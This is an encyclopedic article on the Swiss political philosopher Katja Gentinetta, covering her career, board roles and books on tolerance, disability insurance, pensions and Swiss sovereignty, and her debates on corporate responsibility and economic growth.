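# Katja Gentinetta: career, political philosophy and views on technology

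## Education, career and public roles

Katja Gentinetta (born 1968) is a Swiss political philosopher who has worked independently since 2011 as an author, lecturer, columnist and board member. In German-speaking Switzerland, she is probably best known for presenting a philosophy programme and later co-hosting a political discussion series on television, or for her business column in the Sunday newspaper NZZ am Sonntag. She is also a member of the governing body of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that works in armed conflicts. She was previously deputy director of the Zurich think tank Avenir Suisse, which published studies bearing her name. Her writing on politics and the economy covers tolerance, pensions, Swiss foreign policy, the place of companies in society and digital technology.

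### Studies and first posts

Gentinetta comes from Valais, a mountain canton in south-west Switzerland. She was born in Visp, according to her biography in the ICRC's *The members of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, and grew up in nearby Brig, according to the ICRC's news release on her appointment in 2018.

Gentinetta studied German literature, history and philosophy in Zurich and earned a doctorate in political philosophy at the University of Zurich, with a thesis on tolerance and its limits in a multicultural society. She also studied in Paris at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS), a graduate school for the social sciences. Sources differ on when she studied there. The ICRC lists Paris after the Zurich doctorate, among the places where she completed her studies, while the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Katja Gentinetta is elected President of the Foundation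 Board* (2025) lists Zurich and Paris together as the places where she studied her three subjects.

Gentinetta later took courses at the International Centre for Culture and Management in Salzburg, at the Harvard Kennedy School and, according to Swiss Re's *Katja Gentinetta*, at Sciences Po in Paris and the business school INSEAD in Fontainebleau. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Foundation Board* lists Salzburg, Harvard and INSEAD as continuing education in management and leadership, and the INSEAD course led to a certificate in corporate governance. The Harvard entry is therefore best read as executive training, not a second degree.

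Her first job was directing the Forum Schlossplatz, a museum in Aarau, the capital of the canton of Aargau. She then worked for the canton as project manager for Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition of 2002, and as head of strategy and external affairs. A canton's external affairs are its dealings with the federal authorities, other cantons and, in Aargau's case, German neighbours across the Rhine. The institutions that publish her biography give no dates for these posts, but Expo.02 and her move to Avenir Suisse in 2006 place her work for the canton roughly in the early 2000s.

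### Avenir Suisse, 2006 to 2011

Gentinetta, deputy director of the think tank Avenir Suisse, left at the end of March 2011 after five years, according to the staff pages of its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2011* (2012). That puts her arrival in 2006.

Fourteen large Swiss companies founded Avenir Suisse in 1999. It has a classical liberal outlook, in which politics starts from individual freedom, markets and limited government. In 2011 its team described Avenir Suisse as "independent, but not neutral". The staff publish studies and organise debates on Swiss policy, including pensions, energy, housing and relations with the European Union, but stay out of referendum campaigns.

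Businesses and wealthy individuals fund Avenir Suisse. Since 2005 a separate foundation, the Förderstiftung, has collected their donations and passed them on to Avenir Suisse. The *Jahresbericht 2009* (2011) reports more than 100 donors. Each commits between 100,000 and 1 million francs, and by the end of 2011 the total raised since 2005 had passed 30 million. The 2011 list includes seventeen private donors and many companies, among them ABB, Credit Suisse, Nestlé, Swiss Re, UBS and the Swiss branch of Microsoft. Running the offices in Zurich and Geneva cost 4.8 million francs that year.

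Avenir Suisse's rules do not allow donors to steer its studies. Donors support the programme as a whole, have no say over content and must accept findings that do not suit them. The foundation's committees have no right to give instructions on content either. Members of an advisory programme commission act as "godparents" to individual projects, answering questions and reading drafts, but the director has the last word. Companies that donate still know beforehand that the studies will lean towards the market, because Avenir Suisse describes its values as consistently liberal and market-oriented. Gentinetta's five years there associate her with a market-liberal think tank, but her own positions have to be taken from the texts she signed.

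The think tank filled the gap at the start of 2011 by making two other members of its management vice-directors. Claudia Cuche-Curti, a lawyer and the chief of staff, was to stand in for the director inside the organisation and before the foundation's committees, while the economist Boris Zürcher was to do so in public. Gentinetta's post as deputy director may well have covered both roles. It also involved writing, since the team numbered only 15 to 20 people. She wrote a book on the state pension with Christina Zenker, published in 2009, and contributed the closing chapter to a volume on Swiss sovereignty in 2010.

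The work also included public speaking, and the team made more than 250 appearances in 2010, the most in any year until then (Avenir Suisse, 2011). Gentinetta served under two directors: Thomas Held, who had led the think tank from the beginning, and Gerhard Schwarz, who took over on 1 November 2010, five months before she left. The post of deputy still exists, and Avenir Suisse chose Michele Salvi for it in June 2025 (*Verstärkung aus den eigenen Reihen*, 2025).

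### Television and the newspaper column

Gentinetta spent four years presenting *Sternstunde Philosophie*, a programme on the Swiss public broadcaster SRF in which a presenter interviews a guest at length about a philosophical question or a body of work. The four-year figure comes from *Katja Gentinetta*, a speaker biography dated January 2019 from the Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), an arts centre in Berlin. She had stopped presenting the programme by then.

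At that point she was hosting NZZ Standpunkte with Eric Gujer. The programme belongs to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), the Zurich daily that Gujer edits, but it aired on Swiss television. It covers politics and economics more than philosophy. She was also a regular guest on SRF's "Philosophischer Stammtisch", a discussion programme named after the table a pub keeps for its regulars. Her role there was to argue rather than to ask the questions, as she did on the other two programmes.

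Gentinetta's time on Standpunkte ended between January 2019 and the end of 2021. The evidence for the later date is slight. The ICRC biography says she "will" take up a post in 2022, so it was written before then, and it describes her television work in the past tense. It calls that work two current affairs programmes on public television, a loose label if Sternstunde Philosophie is one of them.

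Her newspaper column has lasted longer. By January 2019 Gentinetta was writing regularly for NZZ am Sonntag, the Sunday paper from the same publishing house, and in June 2021 the Swiss Insurance Association's *Katja Gentinetta* (2021) described her contribution as an economics column. In March 2025 the Geneva Graduate Institute still introduced her as a regular columnist, without naming a newspaper. Her columns are useful sources for her opinions because they are short, signed and dated, but they are tied to the week's news, so her books are a better guide to her settled views.

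### Independent work since 2011

After Avenir Suisse, Gentinetta did not take another full-time post. She has since combined teaching, advising companies, serving on boards and public speaking, in a mix that has changed over the years. Institutions wrote her biographies at different times, often copying earlier versions, and reading them in order shows the changes.

In the spring of 2018 she was managing partner of a consultancy, GENTINETTA*SCHOLTEN, according to the ICRC, which gave no other details about the firm. In 2021 the Swiss Insurance Association described her advisory work as helping companies and institutions with their strategic development and with social and political challenges, which is presumably the kind of work the firm did. Neither that description nor any later biography names the firm, so her partnership is certain only for 2018.

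In 2018 she taught public affairs and philosophy at the universities of St Gallen, Lucerne and Zurich. St Gallen was no longer listed by the end of 2021, but Lucerne and Zurich still were in March 2025. These are lectureships, which in Switzerland usually means teaching single courses alongside other work, and nothing suggests that she has held a chair.

Gentinetta has also sat on company boards, though none of the biographies names the companies. In 2018 there were two, both small or medium-sized enterprises. Her Swiss Re profile, which dates from 2022 or later, lists her as a director of two private companies, perhaps the same ones. Under Swiss law, a board of directors has the ultimate direction of the company and appoints and supervises its managers, and it cannot delegate these duties. Gentinetta, who writes about companies' obligations to society, has therefore also had to approve company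 decisions herself.

Gentinetta was on the board of trustees of the Gebert Rüf Foundation, a private Swiss foundation that funds science and innovation projects, in 2018. Trustees of such a foundation decide its strategy and which projects to support. Later biographies omit this role, so it had probably ended by late 2021.

The European Forum Alpbach is a conference that has brought politicians, academics, business people and students to a mountain village in Tyrol, Austria, every summer since 1945. Gentinetta was its vice-president in 2023, according to the forum's speaker page for that year, *Katja Gentinetta*. The 2024 page listed her instead as a member of the International Advisory Board.

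### The Red Cross, the Stapferhaus and the Geneva Graduate Institute

Gentinetta's best-known office is her seat on the ICRC Assembly, which she took up on 1 April 2018 together with the computer scientist Edouard Bugnion. The Assembly is the ICRC's supreme governing body, which oversees all activities, sets policy and strategy, approves the budget and accounts, and decides whether to recognise new national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The directorate and staff, not the Assembly's members, run relief operations. The Assembly has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss, and the sitting members choose new ones. In 2018 Gentinetta also joined the Assembly Council, a smaller group of Assembly members that prepares the Assembly's work and takes the decisions it delegates.

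Gentinetta's membership of the ICRC Assembly is well documented up to the spring of 2025 and probably continued to the end of her second term in March 2026, but none of the sources cited here confirms a third term. Members serve four years, and the Assembly can renew the term twice, up to an age limit of 72, according to the ICRC's *The Assembly*. Her first term therefore ran to the end of March 2022 and a second to the end of March 2026. The rules allow a third, which would last until 2030, when she will be in her early sixties. Both of the ICRC's own lists include her, but the most recent event in the members' biographies dates from December 2024. The Geneva Graduate Institute's board page is more recent and also mentions the Red Cross, but that sentence repeats the institute's March 2025 announcement word for word and may not have been updated since.

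Gentinetta became president of the Stapferhaus foundation board in 2022. The Stapferhaus, in the small Aargau town of Lenzburg, holds exhibitions about the present, on subjects such as money, home, decision-making, gender, fakes and health. It began in 1960 as a place for conferences and debates in Lenzburg castle. Since 2018 it has had its own building at the railway station, with walls and stairs that the staff can move for each exhibition, and it won the European Museum of the Year Award for 2020. The Stapferhaus' *Feier EMYA & Stabsübergabe Stiftungsratspräsidium* (2021) describes the celebration at which Corina Eichenberger, who had presided over the board for 25 years, handed over to Gentinetta. Gentinetta was still president in late 2026, as the Stapferhaus' *About us* page lists her in that role and also introduces an employee who started in October of that year.

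The canton appoints the president, and the board sets the strategic direction, secures the funding and decides who runs the Stapferhaus. The Stapferhaus spends about 4.5 million francs a year and earns on average some 40 per cent of that from tickets, educational programmes, the bistro and room hire. The rest has to come from public money, foundations, companies and private patrons. In 2025, during Gentinetta's presidency, a team of three took over the management, with two responsible for the artistic side and one for the commercial side. As president, she returned to the kind of work she had started in at Aarau, now in a supervisory role.

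Gentinetta's newest post is president of the Foundation Board, which governs the Geneva Graduate Institute, a university-level school for international relations and development. She joined the board in November 2024, and its members elected her president on 7 March 2025, with effect from 1 July. She succeeded Beth Krasna, who had served on the board for twelve years. The institute's current board page lists Gentinetta as president and Charles Beer, a former education minister of the canton of Geneva, as vice-president.

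## Tolerance, the welfare state and sovereignty

Gentinetta's published work on the state includes a doctoral thesis on tolerance, two books on Swiss social insurance, and several on Switzerland's place among other states. She wrote or edited nearly all the books with others, so most of the positions in them are shared.

### Tolerance

Tolerating a belief or practice means putting up with it despite objecting to it. Someone who doesn't object to a neighbour's religion is therefore not tolerating it. Hastedt holds in *Toleranz* that people can tolerate only what they reject, and that putting up with something doesn't count as tolerance if it comes easily.

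The disapproval also explains why tolerance needs a limit. In *Philosophie und Interdisziplinarität der Toleranz*, Arponen describes tolerating as finding reasons not to object despite one's disapproval. Such reasons might be civil peace or the other person's equal rights. They have to outweigh the disapproval, and tolerance reaches its limit at practices for which they do not. Setting that limit requires a better justification than dislike, because people also dislike the practices they tolerate.

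According to Swiss Re, Gentinetta's thesis dealt with this problem in multicultural societies. The biographies that mention the thesis give its subject but not its title, its year or where she drew the limit.

A nineteenth-century Swiss case illustrates the difficulty. The historian Thomas Maissen recounts it in *Seit wann ist die Schweiz souverän?* (2010), a chapter in a volume that Gentinetta co-edited. The federal constitution of 1848 did not give Jews the right to settle freely, and it restricted freedom of worship. They could live in the country on terms that the Christian majority set. Pressure from France, the Netherlands and the United States brought them freedom of settlement in 1866, and a new constitution guaranteed free worship in 1874, within the bounds of morality and public order. Jews no longer depended on their neighbours' goodwill, though those neighbours may have disapproved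 of them as much as before.

The same constitution made new Catholic bishoprics subject to federal approval. Supporters of the rule said they saw the pope as a foreign power that interfered in national affairs, and did not cite dislike of Catholic doctrine as their reason. But the rule arose during a bitter conflict between liberal governments and the Catholic Church, and it is hard to say how much it served to defend the state and how much it expressed hostility to Catholics. Voters did not remove it until 2001.

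The most serious objection to tolerance as a political ideal is that it leaves power with those who tolerate. In *Toleranz im Konflikt*, Forst describes two opposing views of tolerance, one as mutual respect across deep differences and the other as a condescending and potentially repressive attitude. The position of Swiss Jews before 1866 supports the second view. Defenders usually reply that tolerance between citizens with equal rights is different because neither side can withdraw the other's rights, but this answers the objection only where the law already guarantees that equality.

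### Disability insurance

At Avenir Suisse, the market-liberal think tank, Gentinetta turned to the more practical question of what the state owes people who cannot earn a living. Her first book on it, *Die IV*, written with the economist Monika Bütler (Bütler and Gentinetta, 2007), traces the history of Swiss disability insurance, the Invalidenversicherung or IV, which dates from 1960. In 2006 the scheme took in 9.9 billion francs and ran a deficit of 1.6 billion, and its accumulated debt had reached 9.3 billion. The number of people drawing a pension had risen from 164,329 in 1990 to 298,684.

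Everyone who lives or works in Switzerland belongs to the IV. Contributions of 1.4 per cent of wages, half of them from employers, supplied about 41 per cent of its revenue in 2006, and taxes supplied most of the rest. The law measures disability by lost earning power, not by the medical condition itself. A paraplegic bank clerk who earns as much as a colleague without a disability is not disabled in this sense. The office compares what a person could have earned in good health with what they can still earn after treatment and retraining:

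degree of disability = (income without the impairment − income still possible) ÷ income without the impairment

Someone who could have earned 80,000 francs and can now earn 36,000 has a degree of 55 per cent. Under the 2007 rules, a degree of 40 per cent brought a quarter pension, 50 per cent a half pension, 60 per cent a three-quarter pension and 70 per cent a full pension.

Bütler and Gentinetta begin by arguing for compulsory disability insurance. Disability is rare but can wipe out a person's income, and hardly anyone could save enough to cover the loss. Private insurance is not enough, because many people on low and middle incomes would rely on social assistance instead of paying premiums, and people with a known hereditary illness could not afford a premium that matched their risk. The state therefore has to intervene. Because some of the risks are foreseeable from birth, the scheme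 also redistributes money, and its legitimacy depends on a social consensus that has to be renewed repeatedly.

This form of liberalism gives the state a substantial role. Gentinetta signed a text that accepts compulsion and redistribution where a market would fail, and discusses how the state can provide the insurance without discouraging work. The unsigned preface goes further and rejects an unconditional basic income as more expensive than insurance, although the idea has some support among liberals and libertarians.

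Bütler and Gentinetta also argue that applicants usually know better than the office how much they can work, and that a generous pension gives them a reason to present their health as worse than it is. They cite studies in which a 10 per cent rise in pensions increased the number of recipients by 9 per cent in the United States, 4 per cent in Germany and 2.8 per cent in Canada. These figures support the claim that higher pensions increase the number of recipients, but they vary widely and none is for Switzerland.

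Bütler and Gentinetta found that Swiss IV pensions had stayed roughly constant relative to wages since a large increase in 1973. The basic pension alone therefore cannot explain the growth after 1990, and much of their case depends on additional benefits. An IV pension usually triggers a second pension from the employer's pension fund, and there are supplements for children and for people on low incomes. In 2006 a married man with two children could receive 68,800 francs a year from the IV and the means-tested supplement, and have the family's dental bills paid as well. People with only the statutory minimum from a pension fund, or with interrupted careers, did much worse.

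Rehabilitation was the other weakness. The founders of the IV wanted rehabilitation to come before any pension, but they left the work to four private organisations with too few staff. The measures suited people with physical disabilities, and there were no adequate measures for people with mental illness until the 2007 reform. More than 90 per cent of applications reached the IV after the applicant had been off work for at least a year.

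To test whether an ageing population explained the rise, Bütler and Gentinetta calculated how many people would have drawn a pension in 2006 if the risk at each age had stayed at its 2001 level. Ageing accounted for about a third of the increase among men and less than a tenth among women. That rules out ageing as the main cause, but it does not establish that incentives were the cause. The number of pensions for mental illness had roughly doubled in ten years, to just under 97,500. They warned against treating this as a rise in fraud, because a broader understanding of illness could have had the same effect.

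The preface also describes fraud as a real but minor part of the problem. The Swiss People's Party (SVP) had campaigned in 2003 against "Scheininvalide", people who only pretend to be disabled. The preface proposes stricter conditions for a pension, less income for people who do not work, and a single point of entry to disability insurance, unemployment insurance and social assistance.

### Critics and later reforms

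The fifth revision of the IV, which went to a vote on 17 June 2007, took the same approach. It introduced early intervention and, for the first time, social rehabilitation for people with mental illness. It also limited backdated pensions and ended a supplement for younger recipients. In *JA zur 5. IV-Revision* (2007), a cross-party committee promoted the revision partly as a way to fight abuse, an issue described as secondary in the preface. According to the federal social insurance office's *Argumentarium 5. IV-Revision* (2007), another reason for late applications was that most insured people did not know that the IV offered career advice, retraining and help with finding a job. If so, better information would achieve part of what Bütler and Gentinetta expected from better incentives.

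According to *Integration statt Rente* (2007), a column in the newspaper Südostschweiz, small disability organisations forced the referendum with more than 60,000 signatures, while the large national ones held back for fear of losing. Benteli and Rohrer (2024) record in *Fünfte IV-Revision (2004-2009)* that voters approved the revision.

*Weiterentwicklung der IV* (2017), in the federal journal CHSS, reported that the total number of pensions had fallen by 2017. Critics dispute what the fall means. The street magazine Surprise, in *Herzlichen Dank für die Kritik* (2021), quoted the psychiatrist Doris Brühlmeier as saying that the authorities had declared thousands of sick people healthy and that these people had stayed sick. Bütler and Gentinetta had themselves described this danger. No test of disability is exact, so a stricter one refuses more people who are disabled, just as a laxer one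 accepts more who are not. They cited an American study in which about 20 per cent of recipients were not disabled, while 60 per cent of rejected applicants should have had a pension. Given those error rates, a fall in pensions does not prove success, which also depends on where the people without a pension ended up.

Tschanz (2017) raises a more basic objection to Swiss policy. Disabled people have fewer rights to a place in the labour market in Switzerland than in other Western countries, and the duty to find work seems to fall on them alone. Incentives to work do little for people whom no employer will hire. Bütler and Gentinetta devote a chapter to employers and criticise the failure to involve companies in rehabilitation, but the main proposals in the preface still concern applicants and authorities.

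Parliament has since changed the pension scale. Since 2022 new pensions have risen in small steps between a degree of disability of 40 and 69 per cent, so someone who works a little more no longer loses a quarter of a full pension when their degree falls below 50 or 60 per cent. A fall from 70 to 69 per cent still costs 31 per cent of a full pension, and a fall below 40 per cent still ends the pension altogether.

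### The state pension

The second book concerns the AHV, the state old-age and survivors' insurance in force since 1948. Today's contributions pay for today's pensions, so the scheme depends heavily on the ratio of workers to pensioners. In *Die AHV*, Zenker and Gentinetta (2009) put this ratio at 6.5 contributors per pensioner when the scheme began, 3.5 at the time of writing and 2 by 2050. They expected a financing gap of about 14 billion francs by 2025. In the subtitle, they accuse the scheme of "Alterungsblindheit" (blindness to ageing), because no one had ever seriously discussed adapting it to longer lives.

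By Zenker and Gentinetta's figures, AHV spending grew by 5.2 per cent a year after inflation between 1960 and 2005, more than twice as fast as the economy. Higher spending per pensioner accounted for 3.1 percentage points of that. Past growth was mostly due to political generosity, so the case for a higher pension age depends on the effects ageing would have later.

They blamed political incentives more than individual ones. Every party could win support by expanding the AHV, and direct democracy made reform very difficult once a majority stood to lose from it. They compared Switzerland to an ocean liner, hard to set in motion and hard to turn. The book proposes raising the standard pension age step by step, bringing back a long-term balance sheet of the scheme's obligations, and trimming benefits. In her preface, Bütler, who was not a co-author this time, argues for tying the pension age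 automatically to life expectancy.

Swiss voters have followed this advice only in small part. In 2022 they agreed to raise women's pension age from 64 to 65, the same as men's. An initiative by the youth wing of the liberal FDP would have raised the pension age to 66 and then linked it to life expectancy. Most members of parliament thought it was the wrong time for another increase, according to parliament's summary of the debate, *Für eine sichere und nachhaltige Altersvorsorge (Renteninitiative)*. About three quarters of voters rejected the initiative in March 2024, and on the same day a majority approved a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year. The predicted gap has not opened so far, largely because extra money has gone into the AHV since 2020. Zenker and Gentinetta had assumed unchanged funding, so this does not refute their forecast, but it shows that raising the pension age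 was not the only way to avoid the gap.

Opponents of an automatic link say that average life expectancy is a poor guide for people worn out by physical work. Bütler replies in her preface that early pensions for everyone use up money that could go to those who cannot work as long. Her reply is persuasive only if a reform includes such help, which an automatic rule does not provide.

The political part of the diagnosis has held up better. Rühli (2026) calculated for Avenir Suisse in *Das alte Stimmvolk* that half of the people who actually vote are 60 or older. But younger people also backed higher pensions out of solidarity, as Vaterland (2024) reported, so self-interest is only part of the explanation. The business federation economiesuisse called the government's plan for the next reform a missed opportunity in *Generationengerechtigkeit gerät ins Wanken* (2025) because it left the pension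 age unchanged. Raising the age by at most 19 months would close the new gap until 2055, according to calculations reported by NZZ (2026). A higher value-added tax would make pensioners pay a share too, but would burden poorer households most.

### Sovereignty

In 2010 Gentinetta and the philosopher Georg Kohler edited *Souveränität im Härtetest*, a volume on Swiss self-determination. They define sovereignty as the "greatest possible right to self-determination" (quoted in Maissen), which makes it a matter of degree. A state may keep the formal right to decide but have little influence over what happens to it, and it may gain influence by accepting common rules.

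Maissen objects to this definition in the same volume. Sovereignty in the traditional sense is absolute and the foundation of a state, whereas the editors define it as conditional and as a goal. If sovereignty comes in degrees, a government can present almost any concession as a gain, and no one can say when the state has stopped being sovereign.

Even so, some of Maissen's own historical examples support the editors. Geneva joined the Swiss Confederation in 1815 because its leaders thought it could keep most of its independence inside a larger union. During the First World War, Switzerland was formally sovereign and neutral, yet both sides had commissions in the country to control its trade.

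Gentinetta's *Worum es im Kern geht* (2017) deals with contemporary crises, according to the Haus der Kulturen der Welt. She returned to foreign policy in *Eine Aussenpolitik für die Schweiz im 21. Jahrhundert* (Bernauer, Gentinetta and Kuntz, 2021). According to its table of contents, her contributions are two interviews and the introduction and conclusion, which she wrote with her two co-editors. Specialists wrote the main chapters.

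According to the introduction, great powers now compete more through the economy and technology than through armies, and the main opponents are the United States and China. Switzerland acts alone, but under strong pressure from its surroundings. It wants an independent policy towards China, yet the EU and the United States matter far more to it. Bernauer, Gentinetta and Kuntz ask how Switzerland can pursue its own policy without estranging them, and whether it will join in when they impose sanctions. It did so in February 2022, when it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine. Switzerland was free to refuse the sanctions but had no vote on their content.

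Relations with the EU raise the same problem. Switzerland is not a member but has access to parts of the EU's internal market through bilateral treaties. A framework agreement would have committed it to adopting new EU rules in those areas as they changed. The Swiss government exercised its formal right to decide when it broke off the negotiations in May 2021. Christa Markwalder, a member of parliament and president of the Swiss Society for Foreign Policy, lists the consequences in her preface to the volume. The EU no longer recognised the Swiss stock exchange as equivalent, student exchange and the mutual recognition of product standards had ended or were at risk, and talks on electricity had stopped. In 2023, Patrick Dümmler of Avenir Suisse described a slow erosion of the treaties in the newsletter *Mehrwert im Gesundheitswesen*. Gentinetta wrote neither text, and both writers support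 closer ties with the EU.

Opponents reply that influence is no substitute for the vote. Swiss citizens can reject a federal law in a referendum but not an EU directive, and taking part in discussions in Brussels does not give them that power. Holenstein and Cottier (2021) argue against this view in *Souveränität der Schweiz in Europa*, saying that sovereignty was never an end in itself and is the basis for taking part in Europe. The two sides disagree about whether self-government means making the rules or having some say over rules that will apply anyway.

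Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package of treaties in December 2024. The package would let Swiss officials help prepare the market rules that concern Switzerland and commit the country to adopting those rules as they change. Parliament and voters could still reject a rule, and the EU could then respond with proportionate countermeasures.

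## Companies, growth, work and digital technology

### Whether a company has a home

Switzerland has to deal with companies as well as with other states, and a large company can leave the country more easily than most citizens can. Gentinetta wrote about this in *Haben Unternehmen eine Heimat?* (NZZ Libro, 2016) with Heike Scholten, presumably the other partner in the consultancy GENTINETTA*SCHOLTEN. "Heimat" is the place where someone belongs. The usual term in Swiss business policy is "Standort", a location that a company chooses for its taxes, workforce and infrastructure and can leave for a better one.

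Gentinetta and Scholten spoke with 25 leaders of Swiss business, according to *Mischt euch ein, seid Citoyens!* (2016), a comment by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse. The leaders included both Swiss managers and foreign managers working in Switzerland, according to a catalogue entry for the English edition of Scholten and Gentinetta's book, *Do businesses have a home*.

Gentinetta and Scholten concluded that a company's home is, in principle, the market. A company has to go where it can compete, and nobody can expect it to stay somewhere out of loyalty. But managers who value Switzerland as a location and worry about its future should also do something for it. The two justified this with the economists' saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch. Companies benefit from conditions that other people maintain, so their managers should help maintain those conditions.

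The duty therefore falls on managers more than on companies. Gentinetta and Scholten want managers to see themselves as "citoyens". In French political thought, a citoyen takes part in public affairs for the common good, while a bourgeois looks after private interests. In Switzerland this could mean sitting on a local council or school board, because people with ordinary jobs fill many public offices. The Swiss call this the militia principle, and economiesuisse welcomed the book partly because it supports that principle. The federation added its own point that companies also belong to the society that sets the rules for the market. It described the liberal economic order and the fairly lean Swiss state as results of political participation, which people should not take for granted.

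A company could answer that it already pays its share through taxes and wages. That is fair as far as money goes, but taxes do not fill seats on local councils or persuade voters to keep the economy open. A harder problem is that every company benefits from a stable and open Switzerland whether or not its own managers contribute. A multinational has even less reason to help if it can leave when conditions get worse. Its top managers may also be foreigners who cannot vote in federal referendums and expect to move abroad within five years. An appeal to citizenship works best on managers who are Swiss or plan to stay, but they probably need it least.

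Managers who enter politics also bring their companies' interests. According to economiesuisse, the book encourages them to work for the company and for Switzerland as a business location, as if the two had the same interests. Those interests often coincide, for example over good schools, but they can diverge over a tax break for one industry. A manager who campaigns for such a tax break is acting as a bourgeois.

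Gentinetta returned to the subject in *Staying global means remaining human*, a 2024 interview with the Swiss private banking group EFG International. She was now less worried that companies could go anywhere than that they might soon have fewer places to go. Businesses had operated all over the world for thirty years, she said, and many would now be wondering where to go if the world split into two or more blocs. She expected more demand for responsible business, which to her includes "showing where you belong" in such a world. In 2016 belonging was mainly a matter for managers' consciences, but if blocs do form, sanctions and export controls could force companies to choose.

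In the same interview she rejected the maxim that "the business of business is business", which she attributed to the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman argued that managers work for the owners and have no right to spend the owners' money on social causes. Gentinetta answered that profit already benefits not only shareholders but also employees, who earn a salary and spend it. She also said that companies should turn their work on global problems into a business case. Friedman could have accepted that, since he did not object to good works that are profitable. The two positions conflict only where protecting people or nature costs more than it brings in. When the interviewer asked whether sustainability would have to take priority over profit, Gentinetta replied that companies need to deliver on both, but she did not say which should give way.

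### Growth and its limits

Niko Paech, an economist at the University of Siegen in Germany, thinks economic success and sustainability cannot be combined in this way. He is a leading advocate of degrowth, a deliberate reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. He and Gentinetta published *Streitfrage Wachstum* (roughly "Growth in dispute") in 2022, according to the University of Siegen's list of his publications. They also debated in person at an event held by the research project "Pathways to Sufficiency", and the University of Zurich published a report on the event.

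Both accept that there is an ecological crisis, in the climate and in the loss of species, but Gentinetta does not regard growth as part of the problem. She argued that growth in output makes innovation possible, stimulates people's inventiveness and produces sustainable technologies that would help to overcome the crisis, and that none of this would happen without growth.

Paech's case depends on the difference between relative and absolute decoupling. Total environmental damage can be written as a product:

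damage = economic output × damage per unit of output

Decoupling is relative if damage per unit of output falls more slowly than output rises. If output grows by 2 per cent a year and damage per unit falls by 1 per cent, total damage still rises by about 1 per cent a year. Absolute decoupling means that total damage falls. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, so halving total damage in that time would require cutting damage per unit by three quarters, or almost 4 per cent every year.

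At the Zurich debate, Paech called relative decoupling a "catastrophe" because it would further increase the burden on the environment, and said no one had shown that absolute decoupling was possible. He therefore wants individuals and society as a whole to practise sufficiency (demanding fewer resources), in addition to efficiency (using less for each product) and consistency (using materials and energy that fit natural cycles).

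Paech told the Zurich audience that he was not an enemy of technology. In the abstract of a talk, *„Grünes" Wachstum*, however, he says people must reduce their use of technology, along with industrial production, consumption and transport. He thinks the hope that technical progress could separate growth from damage has long since failed. A chapter heading in his *Befreiung vom Überfluss* describes progress as an illusion and prosperity as the result of plunder. He expects better technology to reduce the damage done by each product, but growth to cancel the gain. Gentinetta expects growth to produce technology good enough to reduce the total damage.

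The evidence on decoupling supports Gentinetta more than Paech allows, at least for carbon dioxide. Britain's emissions have fallen by about half since 1990 while its economy has grown considerably. But those figures exclude emissions from making the goods Britain imports, and a fall in one country's emissions does not show that the world can cut its use of land, water and materials as it gets richer.

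Her claim that innovation depends on growth is harder to defend. An economy that is not growing still replaces worn-out boilers and power stations, and it can replace them with cleaner ones. It can also move money into research from other uses. Growth makes this easier, because no one has to give anything up to fund the research, but that does not mean innovation depends on growth.

The two also disagreed about whose proposal was politically feasible. Paech's requires majority support for lower consumption. In February 2025 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have obliged the economy to stay within the planet's ecological limits, which suggests that such a majority is far off. Gentinetta's approach requires much less of voters, but it depends on technology improving fast enough.

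The argument over growth has continued in *Wachstum* (2025), an issue of APuZ, a German journal of politics and contemporary history, which includes an essay by Paech on prosperity without growth. In the same issue, Ulrike Herrmann agrees with him that green growth is an illusion but adds that capitalism needs growth to remain stable. If she is right, Paech's programme would require a different economic system as well as lower consumption. Lukas Scholle finds neither green growth nor degrowth convincing and proposes growth in welfare instead of growth for its own sake. Gentinetta and Paech could both accept some of that, since neither values output that benefits nobody, but they would still disagree about whether total output should rise.

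### What work is for

In her book with Monika Bütler on disability insurance, Gentinetta treated work mainly as a source of income. In the interview with EFG International, she gave another reason for working, which is that everyone needs a sense of contributing to something bigger. She described this as the meaning of life for each person. A company's purpose can provide this sense.

Gentinetta relied on research from the 1990s by the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner, who studied employees in several industries. As she summarised it, people are happiest at work when they use their expertise to produce excellent results, feel engaged and work effectively. Managers have to set an ethical example and give their staff a sense of belonging. This describes a surgeon or an engineer better than someone who packs parcels under time pressure, and it is more advice to employers about motivation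 than a theory of work. But it implies that people who lose their jobs lose more than a wage, and that a pension can make up for only part of the loss.

It is unclear whether she supports an unconditional basic income, a payment to everyone whether or not they work. The disability book rejects the idea, but in an unsigned preface. Her remarks about meaning do not settle the question, since a supporter could argue that a basic income would free people to look for work they find worthwhile, and an opponent that it would leave some people without such work.

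### Digitalization and AI

The interviews, event reports and biographies cited here contain no statement by Gentinetta on AI or digitalization. In 2024 she talked about the future of companies and happiness at work without mentioning AI. The Swiss Insurance Association introduced her as an expert in June 2021, but its short profile includes none of her opinions.

She may well have written or spoken about the subject elsewhere, most likely in her economics column for NZZ am Sonntag or on television. She showed confidence in new technology in her argument with Paech, but that argument concerned the environment, and she could expect a great deal from cleaner energy and still be wary of AI.
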